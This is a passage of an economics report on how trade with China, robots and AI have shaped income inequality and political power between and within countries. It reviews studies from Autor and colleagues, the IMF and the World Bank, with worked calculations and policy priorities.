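where ΔMⱼ is the growth in American imports from China in industry j, Lᵢⱼ is the number of workers in that industry in area i, Lⱼ is the number in the whole country, and Lᵢ is the area's total employment. Suppose an area with 10,000 workers employs 1,000 of the country's 50,000 furniture makers, and imports of Chinese furniture rise by $1 billion. The area has 2% of the industry, so its share of the new imports is $20 million, or $2,000 per worker. An area of the same size with 1,000 aircraft workers would have almost no exposure, even though it has just as many factory jobs.

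Imports can also grow because American demand for a product grows, which would help local factories and hide the effect of competition. The researchers therefore used only the part of import growth predicted by Chinese sales to eight other high-income countries. This assumes that rich countries did not all raise their demand for the same goods at the same time. The estimates changed little when the researchers left out construction materials, computers, or clothing, shoes and textiles, where the assumption was most doubtful. They also found little sign that the exposed areas had already been losing factory jobs unusually fast in the 1970s and 1980s.

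For each extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade, the share of the working-age population employed in manufacturing fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Between 2000 and 2007, an area at the 75th percentile of exposure lost an additional 4.5% of its manufacturing workers compared with an area at the 25th percentile. Its employment rate fell by an additional 0.8 percentage points, and its average weekly earnings fell by 0.8% relative to the other area.

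Government payments replaced little of the lost income, and most did not come from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the main federal scheme for workers who lose their jobs to imports. In exposed areas, disability insurance payments per head rose more than thirty times as much as payments from that scheme. Disability benefits usually continue until retirement or death, so many recipients had left the labour force for good.

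Chinese competition stopped growing around 2010, but its effects lasted long afterward. Autor and colleagues estimate that by 2019 it had reduced the share of working-age Americans in manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points, 55% of the total fall. Few of the people affected found other work, and the overall employment rate fell 86% as much as the share in manufacturing. Few people left the affected areas, apart from immigrants and Americans aged 25 to 39.

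### Places that recovered and workers who did not

*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used census and payroll records to follow the same workers from 2000 to 2019. It found that one standard deviation of additional exposure to Chinese import competition, a typical difference between areas, reduced manufacturing employment by 1.4% of an area's initial working-age population, or about one factory worker in seven. Employment in other sectors eventually rose by 3.5%, so the exposed areas ended the period with more jobs than they would otherwise have had. Almost all of the recovery came after 2010.

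The original workers mostly did not share in the job growth. Factory workers in areas exposed to import competition were more likely than others to stop working or to move to lower-paid jobs, and less likely to find work elsewhere. More than 95% of the net new jobs went to college graduates. Native-born Hispanic workers and college-educated immigrants from Asia and elsewhere accounted for most of the gains, while white and Black Americans without degrees had fewer jobs in total. Many of the new jobs were in hospitals, schools, shops and restaurants. Because population grew faster than employment, the employment rate in these areas was still about one percentage point lower in 2019.

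Policymakers who looked only at the number of jobs would have concluded that these areas had recovered. Concept 2 inequality, which gives each person their country's average income, has the same problem. A place's average can rise because new people arrive and prosper, while existing residents become worse off.

### How large was the American loss?

*The China Shock Revisited* (Bloom, Handley and colleagues, 2024) uses confidential census records of individual workplaces and finds that growth in service jobs offset manufacturing job losses on average, even between 1997 and 2007. About 40% of the manufacturing loss came from workplaces that stayed open but changed their main activity, for example from making goods to designing or distributing them. Official statistics then count the remaining workers at these sites under services instead of manufacturing, although they have not changed employer.

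The difference from the earlier results comes largely from choices about measurement. Bloom and colleagues used a newer industry classification, divided imports by the size of the American market instead of by the number of workers, and started in 1997 instead of 2000. They grant that none of these choices is necessarily right or wrong. Their results also vary widely across the country. In large cities and on the West Coast, where many people had degrees, service jobs grew by much more than manufacturing jobs fell. In much of the South and Midwest, the new service jobs barely replaced the lost factory jobs. They estimate that this difference explains half of the gap in job growth between the two kinds of area, which was about one percentage point a year. A favourable national average can therefore occur alongside a large increase in inequality between regions.

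A separate dispute concerns how many jobs the country lost in total. The method compares more exposed areas with less exposed ones, so it cannot detect an effect that reached all areas equally, such as jobs that cheaper Chinese parts may have created everywhere. Archbridge Institute's *The Real Story of the China Shock* criticises politicians who use the research to claim that the country as a whole lost up to 2.4 million jobs. In May 2025 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, put the figure at 3.7 million, which Civitas Outlook (2025) judged to be at least two to four times too high.

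In their 2013 paper, Autor and colleagues attributed 44% of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to all growth in Chinese imports, but only 21%, or about 1.5 million workers, to the growth that came from changes in China. Both figures assume that gains elsewhere did not match the losses in exposed areas. The researchers defend this assumption by pointing out that China bought far less from the United States than it sold there. During the 2000s, China's current-account surplus averaged 5% of its national income, and the US deficit averaged 5% of its own. The argument is reasonable, and evidence from Germany and Switzerland supports it. Both countries sold much more to China over these years and had smaller manufacturing losses.

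Americans also gained from lower prices. In most models of the whole economy, trade with China made the United States slightly richer. But Autor and colleagues find that, even with generous estimates of the price reductions, average real income fell in a substantial number of areas. The evidence for local harm is much stronger than the evidence for a national loss of jobs.

### Tariff cuts in India and Brazil

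Opening to trade also had uneven effects inside developing countries. After a balance-of-payments crisis in 1991, India cut its average tariff from more than 80% to 37% within about five years. Petia Topalova's *Trade Liberalization, Poverty, and Inequality* (2005) compared districts whose main industries lost a lot of protection with districts whose industries lost little. Poverty fell across India in the 1990s, but more slowly in the exposed rural districts. A district with the average tariff cut had a poverty rate about 2 percentage points higher than a similar district with none. That setback equaled about 15% of India's progress against poverty over the decade.

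Topalova found no effect on inequality within districts. The harm appeared in the poverty rate and in the differences between districts, so an official who tracked only each district's Gini would have missed it. Very few workers moved between districts or industries, and the effect on poverty was largest in states whose labour laws made it hard for firms to adjust. Since the method compares districts, it doesn't show whether the reforms raised or lowered poverty in India as a whole. Faster national growth could have more than offset the harm in exposed districts.

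Brazil cut its average tariff from about 31% to 13% between 1990 and 1995. In *Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics* (2017), Rafael Dix-Carneiro and Brian Kovak used employment records to follow local labour markets for two decades. Wages and formal employment fell in the regions more exposed to the cuts relative to other regions, and the gap kept growing. The effect on regional earnings was three times as large after 20 years as after 10. Standard theory predicts that the gap should shrink as workers leave low-wage places and firms move in. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak argue that it grew because firms in the exposed regions gradually stopped replacing machinery, and as businesses closed, the remaining ones lost nearby suppliers and customers.

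Inequality widened in these regions but not in Brazil as a whole. Latin America was the one part of the world where national inequality tended to fall. In the American, Indian and Brazilian studies, workers moved less than economists had expected, so an industry's losses stayed in the places where it had operated. Assistance lasting only a year or two would have been too short in all three countries.

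### Robots in rich countries and jobs in poor ones

Automation spread through factories over the same decades, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of trade. In their 2013 study, Autor, Dorn and Hanson took account of how many people in each area did routine work, the kind that computers and machines replace most easily. Areas with more routine work lost more manufacturing jobs, but accounting for this hardly changed the estimated effect of Chinese imports.

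In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo used a similar design to study industrial robots. They combined the spread of robots in each industry with each commuting zone's mix of industries, and used robot adoption in European countries to predict adoption in the United States. Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered an area's employment rate by about 0.4 percentage points and its wages by about 0.8%, relative to other areas. The estimated national effect was about half as large, 0.2 percentage points on employment and 0.42% on wages, because robots also make goods cheaper for buyers elsewhere. The United States added roughly one robot per thousand workers over the period, which implies a loss of about 400,000 jobs. Manual workers and people without degrees lost the most.

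In *Robots at Work* (2018), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels found more favourable effects in industry data for 17 countries. Robots raised productivity and did not significantly reduce total hours worked, although low-skilled workers' share of those hours fell. The two studies' results differ on how robots affected the number of jobs, but in both, less skilled workers lost ground, which matters most for inequality within countries.

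Rich countries' use of robots can also reduce employment in the poorer countries that export to them. Marius Faber's *Robots and Reshoring* (2020) compared Mexican local labour markets that depended to different degrees on American industries adopting robots. Employment and exports fell in the more dependent areas relative to the others, because American firms could do at home some of the work they had been sending to Mexico.

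In *Robots, Tasks, and Trade* (2023), Erhan Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers studied trade between rich and poorer countries in general. They found that rich-country industries that adopted more robots imported more from poorer countries within the same broad industry, and that their exports to those countries grew even more.

The two findings are compatible because automation lets a firm make more of its own parts, which hurts foreign suppliers, but also lowers its costs and raises its sales, which helps them. Suppose an American carmaker produces 100 cars and buys 40% of the parts from Mexico, enough for 40 cars. Robots allow it to make more parts itself, so the Mexican share falls to 35%. If lower costs raise its sales to 120 cars, it buys enough Mexican parts for 42 cars, and Mexico gains. If sales rise only to 110, it buys enough for 38.5, and Mexico loses. Mexico specialises in assembly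 work that robots can take over and exports mainly to one country, so it was more likely than most poorer countries to lose. The average in Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers' data is therefore a poor guide to countries like Mexico, and Faber's result is a poor guide to countries that sell raw materials or components that robots cannot make.

More trade does not necessarily raise wages. If a poorer country's imports rise by more than its exports, its consumers gain from cheaper goods, but some of its manufacturers lose business. It is therefore still uncertain whether automation in rich countries slowed convergence. If it did, the effect was too small to prevent the large fall in inequality between countries after 2000.

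### Corporate concentration

The largest American companies held a growing share of corporate assets over these decades, as they had for most of the century. Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann (2024) used tax statistics in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* to estimate that the top 1% of corporations held about 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97% by the late 2010s. The share held by the top 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. Concentration rose mainly in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and mainly in services, retail and wholesale afterwards.

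Chinese competition came too late to have started this trend, but it may have added to it. Bloom and colleagues find that firms with more than 1,000 employees accounted for about three-quarters of the service jobs that resulted from Chinese competition. Large firms could close a factory, buy the goods from China and expand in design, management or distribution, which a small manufacturer could rarely do.

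A high share of national assets is only weak evidence of power. A large company can still face strong competitors, including foreign ones that do not appear in American tax data. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann also find that concentration rose most in industries that invested heavily in research and information technology, and that these industries grew faster. This suggests that many firms became large because they were productive. But a large, productive firm can have more influence over politicians and suppliers than a small one, and an asset share does not measure that influence.

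Personal wealth also became more concentrated at the very top. According to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*, the share of global wealth held by the richest 0.001% of adults, fewer than 60,000 people, rose from almost 4% in 1995 to more than 6%. The global income Gini fell over most of that period.

### Votes and autocracy

Import competition changed how people voted in the places it affected. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025) report in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* that exposed American areas elected more right-wing Republicans, often in place of moderate Democrats. In Europe, exposed areas moved towards nationalist and isolationist parties. The World Inequality Lab lists trade shocks among the reasons the political divide between large cities and smaller towns in many rich democracies is now wider than at any time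 in a century.

It is less clear how much of the change in national politics this explains. *You Autor Know*, an essay from the American think tank AEI, calculates that the difference in job losses between more and less exposed areas came to one in 22 manufacturing workers, or four to five people per thousand of working age. It argues that a loss of this size could hardly have caused a populist backlash by itself. The comparison between areas is good evidence that trade moved some votes, but it cannot show that trade decided who governed the country, because many other things were changing at the same time.

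The concentration of political power changed separately, and much of the change took place in countries that gained from trade. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden uses ratings from thousands of experts to classify countries as democracies or autocracies. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 74% of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2025, up from 50% in 2005. The number of democracies rose from 36 in 1975 to a peak of 95 in 2016, and has since fallen to 87.

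As with income, the result depends on how countries are weighted. If every country counts equally, the average level of democracy has fallen by 10% since its peak in 2012 and is back to its 1995 level. If countries are weighted by population, it has fallen by 30% since its peak in 2003, when the steep decline in global income inequality began, and is back to its 1978 level. If they are weighted by the size of their economies, it has fallen by more than 36% since 2000. Part of this last decline follows from convergence, because China's growing share of world output put more of the world economy under an autocratic government even in years when no country's political system changed.

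The 74% figure also depends on where V-Dem draws the line between democracy and autocracy. Our World in Data, using the same classification, finds that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. India, with 1.4 billion people, accounts for most of that net fall, because V-Dem now classes it as an autocracy that holds elections. Nord and colleagues list 21 countries, including Indonesia and Mexico, that are so close to the line that they could belong on either side.

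Some political scientists doubt that expert ratings reliably track recent trends. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) found little evidence of a worldwide decline in more objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections. Experts may have become more pessimistic, or rulers may have learned to weaken courts and newspapers while still holding elections they sometimes lose. The 30% fall in the population-weighted index is better evidence of growing concentration than the jump from 50% to 74%, because the index does not depend on the dividing line, but it relies on the same experts.

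### What a policymaker in 1990 would have needed to measure

A government in 1990 could not have foreseen all these harms by tracking any one of the usual income measures, and some of those measures would have looked reassuring while a harm was under way.

| Harm | Measure that reveals it | Measure that hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting job losses among American factory workers | Within-country inequality, by area and for the same workers over time | National income per head; total jobs in each area |
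| Slower progress against poverty in exposed Indian districts | Poverty and average income by district | India's average income; inequality inside each district |
| Lost export work in parts of Mexico | Jobs and exports by area, linked to buyers' use of robots | Inequality in the country that installed the robots |
| Growing income gaps in money | Absolute Gini | Global Gini |
| Growing weight of the largest firms | Top firms' share of assets | Any measure of household income |
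| More people under autocratic rule | Population-weighted measures of democracy | Income inequality between countries |

For the harms from trade, the choice of measure mattered more than a shortage of data. The formula that Autor, Dorn and Hanson later used needs only the number of workers by industry in each area, which the American government already collected, and a forecast of imports by industry. With these, officials could have listed the areas most at risk before the losses began.

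The effects of import competition were hard to forecast. In 1991 low-income countries supplied only 9% of American manufacturing imports. Autor and colleagues recall that economists in the 1990s expected trade with these countries to have modest effects. They also assumed that workers would move to other industries and regions, spreading the losses thinly across all low-paid workers. An official who accepted that theory would have watched the national wage gap between skilled and unskilled workers, and would not have looked for towns where people stopped working. Better data would not have corrected the assumption that people move. Earlier American studies had already found that less educated workers seldom left areas in decline.

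Income figures could have given only partial warning of changes in political power. A forecaster who expected China to grow quickly and remain a one-party state could have predicted that autocracies would control a larger share of world output. But the income data of 1990 would not have predicted the weakening of democracy in India or the United States, which came from the decisions of elected governments. To notice it in time, an observer would have had to track press freedom, the independence of the courts and the legislature's control over the executive in each country every year.

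## Gaps between countries: how AI could move them

AI could slow or reverse the recent convergence in countries' average incomes if it raises incomes more in rich countries than in poor ones. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank think this is likely. By the IMF's estimate, the ratio of average income in the United States to that in low-income countries would rise by only about 3% over ten years. But the IMF's model assumes modest gains from AI and leaves out profits paid to foreign owners and the replacement of workers, both of which could hurt poor countries.

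### How much of a country's work AI can affect

Generative AI, which produces text, code and images, mostly affects work that people do at a desk. Economists call a job exposed if AI could do or speed up many of its tasks. A smaller share of jobs is exposed in poor countries because more of their people farm, build, or sell goods in person.

The main international figures appear in the World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that year's World Development Report. They come from a study of 137 countries by Gmyrek, Viollaz and colleagues, which the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Bank produced together. It relies on scores for 3,123 tasks in 436 occupations, which rate how easily generative AI could automate each task. If nearly all of an occupation's tasks score high, AI could replace the worker. If only some do, the worker is more likely to keep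 the job and do it faster with AI's help. When it launched the report, the World Bank (2026) published these shares of employment:

| | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs at risk of automation | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Jobs that AI could make more productive | 16.2% | 18.7% |

Workers in rich countries are more than three times as likely as workers in developing countries to hold a job at risk from AI, but only slightly more likely to hold one that AI could improve. Jobs that AI could improve outnumber jobs at risk by 3.6 to 1 in developing countries and by 1.3 to 1 in rich countries.

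These scores measure what AI could do, but a firm without reliable electricity cannot use it. Low exposure protects workers from replacement while also limiting how much AI can add to a country's output.

*The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), uses a much looser definition. It counts a job as highly exposed if its score is above the median for all occupations, whether AI would replace the worker or help them. By that definition, 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed, 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. The IMF's 26% and the World Bank's 4.5% therefore measure different things.

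A country can also be exposed to AI through its migrants. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, 2026) estimates exposure for 141 countries and finds it 50% higher in Europe and Central Asia than in Sub-Saharan Africa. Tajikistan's own exposure is below average, but money sent home by workers in Russia, where jobs are very exposed, equals 37% of its gross domestic product (GDP). If AI cut those workers' wages, Tajik families would lose income, but the loss would not directly lower Tajikistan's GDP per head because GDP does not count money sent from abroad.

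### Readiness and actual use

The IMF scores countries' readiness for AI from 0 to 1. Its index combines digital infrastructure, skills and labour policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation. Singapore scores 0.80, the United States 0.77, China 0.64, India 0.49 and Nigeria 0.34.

AI use differs much more between countries than readiness or exposure does. In April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. Internet users in high-income countries were therefore about 36 times as likely to use it as those in low-income countries, although exposure was only about three times as high. The World Bank warns that these figures, which come from website traffic, may count people in rich countries more than once if they use several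 devices. They also miss much of the AI use in China. But they understate the gap between whole populations, because fewer people in poor countries are online.

Data from AI companies show a similar pattern. Anthropic (2025) found that people in Singapore used its Claude models 4.6 times as much as the country's population would predict, and people in Canada 2.9 times as much. The company warned that AI could reverse the recent decades of convergence between countries if those with high use also gain more from it. OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) compares the more than 70 countries where ChatGPT use is highest. People in some of them use three times as much of ChatGPT's advanced reasoning as people in others, and income alone does not explain the difference.

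The gap is smaller among businesses. In 2026 the World Bank surveyed formal firms with at least five employees. About 20% of firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand had recently used an AI chatbot, compared with 34% in the United States, though the rates in Kenya and Nigeria were close to the American one. The gap was proportionally wider for AI agents and automated workflows, which were used by 10% of firms in the six countries and 24% in the United States. The survey leaves out the smallest businesses, but in low-income and lower-middle-income countries nearly 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves.

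The World Bank estimates that lower adoption accounts for about two-thirds of the gap in expected productivity gains between advanced and developing economies, and lower exposure for the rest. This matters for policy because a government can raise adoption much faster than it can move millions of farmers into office work. Technologies are also reaching poor countries faster than they used to. The steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, while middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch.

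In the World Bank's baseline scenario, the gap in the share of people using AI would grow from 24 percentage points to 46 by 2035. Use in developing countries would rise more than tenfold over those years, but from a very low base.

### Access to models and compute

A few countries build the most advanced AI. The World Bank lists 17 leading publicly traded AI-related companies. Eleven are American, two are Chinese, and the rest are in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Five American companies that run very large data centres expected to spend more than $750 billion on them in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output. The paper *Position* (2026), which argues for taxes on the use of AI, describes a "Compute North" that controls advanced chips and a "Compute South" that has to rent them.

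Countries can use advanced models without building them, and older capabilities quickly become cheap. In 2022, the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters, the internal numbers that store what a model has learned. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, was about as capable. Over the same period, the price of a given amount of output at that level fell from about $20 to a few cents.

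Poor countries can get last year's AI cheaply, but the newest systems cost much more. This gap matters little for a chatbot that advises farmers, but much more if the main gains come from the most capable systems, such as agents that do scientific research. Cheap access also depends on companies continuing to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The share of notable new models that are open has been falling since 2020.

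Investment in data centres is spreading to some middle-income countries. Data centres accounted for more than a fifth of all foreign investment in entirely new facilities in 2025, and Brazil, Thailand, India and Malaysia were among the ten countries that attracted the most. But the host countries still depend on others, because the data centres need foreign chips and often belong to foreign companies.

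### Where the profits go

GDP measures what people and firms produce within a country. National income subtracts the profits that go to foreign owners and adds what residents earn abroad. Suppose an American company's data centre in Malaysia adds $100 million a year to Malaysian output, of which $10 million goes to local wages and taxes and $90 million to the American owner as profit. Malaysia's GDP rises by $100 million and its national income by $10 million. A between-country measure based on GDP per head would show ten times the gain Malaysians received.

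When a country buys AI from abroad, part of the gain goes to the seller's country. If a Kenyan firm uses an AI service to produce $300 more and pays an American company $100 for it, Kenya's GDP rises by $200 and the other $100 goes to the United States. If a few companies controlled the best models, they could raise prices and keep more of the gain from every country that used those models.

Developing countries also earn money by supplying the AI industry. They account for between a third and 39% of exports of AI-related goods, depending on the definition, with China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand exporting the most. But the most valuable work, such as chip design, is done in a few advanced economies, and some of the other work pays very little. In 2023, some Kenyan workers who labelled data for training advanced models earned $1.32 to $2.00 an hour, when the minimum wage was about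 $1.20.

Tax could reinforce this pattern. *Position* points out that the countries where chips and AI companies are located can decide how to tax them, while most other countries cannot. Poor countries would therefore have little claim on this revenue unless rich ones agreed to share it, for example through a global dividend.

### The loss of low-wage export work

Many countries grew richer by selling the work of low-paid people to richer countries, first in factories and later in call centres and back offices. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warn that AI and related automation could reverse the gains that developing countries have made from joining the world economy. They give three reasons. AI tends to reduce the need for labour, which is what poor countries have most of. It also tends to reduce the need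 for natural resources, which many of them export. And it produces markets in which a few winners, mostly in rich countries, take most of the profit.

Low wages give a country an advantage only while machines cannot do the work more cheaply, as India's textile workers found in the nineteenth century.

AI's effect on countries that export natural resources is less certain. AI may help firms use materials more efficiently, but data centres and chips need minerals that several developing countries produce. Those countries could gain from AI even if exporters of other materials lost.

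In services, the evidence of harm is growing but mixed. The World Bank reports that jobs outsourced to developing countries through one large freelance platform fell by 39% in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. In South Asia, monthly listings for the white-collar jobs most exposed to AI and easily replaced by it fell by about 20%. Hiring slowed more at multinational companies and their suppliers than at firms serving only local customers, as one would expect if companies were moving automated work out of the region.

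Across 84 economies, the release of ChatGPT strongly reduced job postings in exposed occupations in rich countries. The estimated reduction elsewhere was much smaller and not statistically significant, though online job postings cover only part of the labour market in poor countries. Some studies find that AI increases outsourcing by making foreign workers more productive, and others find no effect.

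Small job losses could still matter, because export services provide many of the better-paid jobs in these countries. In Kenya, information technology, professional services and finance provided only 2% of jobs but 19% of economic growth between 2006 and 2019. The 4.5% of jobs at risk in developing countries may therefore include a large part of the work that could help them catch up with richer countries.

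The World Trade Organization (WTO)'s *World Trade Report 2025*, which the World Bank cites, estimates that AI could raise world trade by 34 to 37% by 2040. AI can translate documents, speed up customs clearance and help firms find foreign buyers. Better translation could also let more people sell services abroad. But a forecast of total trade is a poor guide to which countries would gain. For example, world trade could grow by a third while the Philippines lost its call centres, if other countries sold more chips and software.

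### What the IMF model predicts

Cerutti and colleagues combine exposure, readiness and access in one calculation. They start from an estimate of how much AI would raise total factor productivity, which is the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They then adjust that estimate for each region:

Gainᵢ = Benchmark gain × (Readinessᵢ × Exposureᵢ) / (Readiness_b × Exposure_b) × Accessᵢ

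where i is the region and b is the country that the benchmark comes from. The researchers then divide the gain among three sectors according to each sector's exposure. The sectors are services and other goods that countries do not trade, ordinary traded goods, and AI-intensive industries such as finance, computing and pharmaceuticals.

In the first of these sectors, for example, the United States has an exposure of 0.67 and a readiness of 0.77, which multiply to 0.52. Low-income countries have an exposure of 0.47 and a readiness of 0.35, which multiply to 0.16. With equal access, their productivity gain is just under a third of the American gain.

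The benchmark comes from low-case and high-case simulations of the British economy, which imply US productivity gains of 1.5% and 4.3% over ten years. Economists disagree widely about the size of these gains. Daron Acemoglu estimates about 0.7%, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel give a median of 6.8%.

Cerutti and colleagues put the gains into a model of the world economy in which firms, households and governments respond by changing their investment, spending and trade. In the main scenario, access equals 1 everywhere, so no country has trouble obtaining AI. After ten years, AI has raised output by the following amounts:

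| Region | High case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Other emerging economies, mainly in Asia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world | 2.2% | 0.7% |
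| World | Nearly 4% | 1.3% |

The paper is inconsistent about some of these results. Its introduction gives the American gains as 5.6% and 1.9%. Its abstract says the gain in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries, while the introduction says up to double. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also makes the larger claim.

In the table, the American gain is exactly twice the low-income gain. The average gain across all advanced economies, weighted by output, is about 4.9%, which is 1.8 times the low-income figure and 2.2 times the figure for the "rest of the world" group. The model's low-income group contains only eight countries, including Bangladesh, Nigeria and Cambodia, while Ethiopia and many other very poor countries are in the "rest of the world". "More than double" is therefore right for some of the poorest countries but not for the group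 the paper labels low-income.

Either phrase makes the effect on inequality sound larger than it is. In the high case, American income is multiplied by 1.054 and low-income countries' income by 1.027, so the ratio between them rises by 1.054/1.027 − 1, or 2.6%. The ratio rises by 2.8% with the introduction's figure for the United States, and by 0.9% in the low case. If the average American earned 10 times as much as the average person in a low-income country, AI would raise this to less than 10.3 times. The low-income country could offset this increase by growing about a quarter of a percentage point faster each year.

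The researchers also tested two scenarios using the high case. In the first, they halved access for low-income countries and for all emerging economies except China, as might happen if rich countries restricted exports of advanced chips. Output gains in those countries fell by about one percentage point on average, and the gain in the United States was more than three times the gain in low-income countries. The income ratio would rise by roughly 3.6%. In the second, they raised readiness in each group of poorer countries to the level of its best-prepared member, so that India and Indonesia, for example, matched Malaysia. The change narrowed the gap but did not close it.

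In the model, AI makes rich countries' local services, such as health care and education, much more productive and therefore cheaper, which lowers the value of the dollar against poorer countries' currencies. At market exchange rates, the gap would therefore widen by less than 2.6%, and it might narrow.

### Why the change could be much larger

The IMF model's assumptions about AI may already be too modest. The World Bank cites a study that found output per hour in American businesses in 2026 was 2.2% above what forecasters had expected in January 2020, and attributed the difference to AI. It is hard to separate AI's effect from everything else that happened after 2020. But if the study is even roughly right, AI has already raised American output by more than it does over a whole decade in the model's low case.

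AI affects convergence much more under more optimistic assumptions. In the most favourable scenario that the World Bank reports, AI raises average growth in the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing economies. Over ten years, the ratio of advanced economies' output to developing economies' output would fall by about 25% without AI but only about 12% with it, so convergence would continue at less than half the speed. These growth rates are for total output. Because population is growing faster in developing countries, income per person would converge even more slowly.

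Transformative AI, meaning AI able to do nearly all economically valuable work, could change the gap far more. If it doubled American output and the percentage gain in low-income countries were still half as large, an income ratio of 10 would become 13.3. That two-to-one split might not hold, because AI that could do manual as well as office work would affect almost every job everywhere. Low exposure would then no longer limit poor countries' gains, and each country's gains would depend on its readiness and access to AI.

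The larger danger is that wages would fall. Most people in poor countries live mainly by their work, and they own little of the capital that would replace it. If machines did nearly everything, a country's income would depend mostly on how much capital, land and natural resources its residents owned. Countries could no longer become rich by exporting cheap labour.

The World Bank is more optimistic. It argues that AI could help developing countries do in ten years what might otherwise take a hundred, because it can supply medical, technical and business expertise that would take generations to train. This could narrow the gap between countries if the expertise stayed cheap and local people owned the businesses that used it. The outcome depends on whether poor countries mainly buy AI to do work they lack the skills for or mainly compete with it.

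### What this measure would put first

A policymaker who cared most about gaps between countries would start with electricity and internet access, because low AI adoption explains most of the gap in expected gains. Nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity, and more than two-thirds have no reliable internet. The World Bank and its partners aim to bring electricity to 300 million people in the region by 2030 through their Mission 300 programme. Schooling matters too, because 89% of ten-year-olds in the region cannot read and understand a simple text.

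Affordable access would come next. The most common reasons firms in the World Bank's survey gave for not using AI were that they knew too little about it and that it cost too much. Governments can cut taxes on cheap phones, publish guides to tools that work, and support services that run on basic phones. One service, Ask Viamo Anything, answers spoken questions over a voice call, so people can use it without a smartphone or the ability to read.

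Sharing computing power can lower costs for countries too small to build their own data centres. African Union countries have begun to finance regional data centres together, and India offers computing power at reduced prices to start-ups and researchers. Shared computing is a lower priority for the poorest countries, where a data centre may take scarce electricity from homes and clinics.

Money for adapting AI tools to local conditions may do more good. An AI model from the United Kingdom that identified patients likely to have COVID-19 became much less accurate when researchers tested it on patients in Viet Nam. In Nigeria, an AI tool for doctors recommended too many laboratory tests because it had learned from medical practice in richer countries. Tools that fit local conditions can work very well. For example, a randomised trial in Ghana found that a text-message mathematics tutor raised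 scores by about a year of learning, at a running cost of about $5 per student.

Even a cheap tool can widen gaps if people cannot judge its advice. In Kenya, an AI adviser helped small businesses that were already doing well but hurt weaker ones, whose owners more often followed generic advice that did not suit their business. Programmes that offer such tools therefore need to budget for training and follow-up.

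Protecting export-led development is harder, because firms and governments abroad often make the decisions that matter most. Countries such as India and the Philippines can help workers move from routine call-centre tasks to services in which AI assists them, and can avoid taxing hiring more heavily than software purchases. They also need rich countries to keep their markets open. Korinek and Stiglitz propose reforming how countries govern the world economy so that developing countries share more of AI's benefits. By this measure, a subsidy that helped American firms use AI to bring work back from the Philippines would count as a harm, even if it raised American wages.

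## Gaps within countries: wages, capital and AI profits

AI could make a country richer and still widen the gaps among its residents. It can narrow pay gaps by making weaker workers better at their jobs or by taking over tasks that high earners do. It can widen them by replacing the routine work in which many people begin their careers. It can also shift income from labour to capital, that is, from people who work to people who own companies, data centres and robots. Capital ownership is much more concentrated than pay, so a large enough shift would raise inequality even if wages became more equal.

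### Pay gaps between workers

Early studies of AI at work suggested that it could narrow pay gaps. *AI's Impact on Income Inequality in the US*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, summarises studies of lawyers, software engineers, customer service agents and management consultants. In each occupation, the least skilled or experienced people gained much more productivity than their stronger colleagues. If pay followed productivity, this would reverse a long trend, because new automation technologies account for about 50 to 70% of the rise in American wage inequality over the previous 40 years.

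These studies compare people who have the same job and keep it. If a firm's weakest agents start handling as many calls as its best ones, the firm might raise their pay or employ fewer agents.

AI can also help people move into better jobs. Fox Business, in *AI raises average wages by 21% and substantially reduces wage inequality*, describes a model co-written by the Stanford economist Lukas Althoff. In the model, AI lowers the skill a task requires, so a legal assistant can compete for drafting work that once went only to lawyers. This reduces wage inequality, but the effect is smaller because less skilled workers find AI harder to adopt.

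Evidence on hiring is less encouraging. In 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations AI affects most had fallen by more than a tenth since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Comparing workers within the same firms rules out some other causes, such as a bad year for one employer, but not all. The result is compatible with the studies of novices, because a tool that helps beginners work like experts can also reduce experts' need for beginners.

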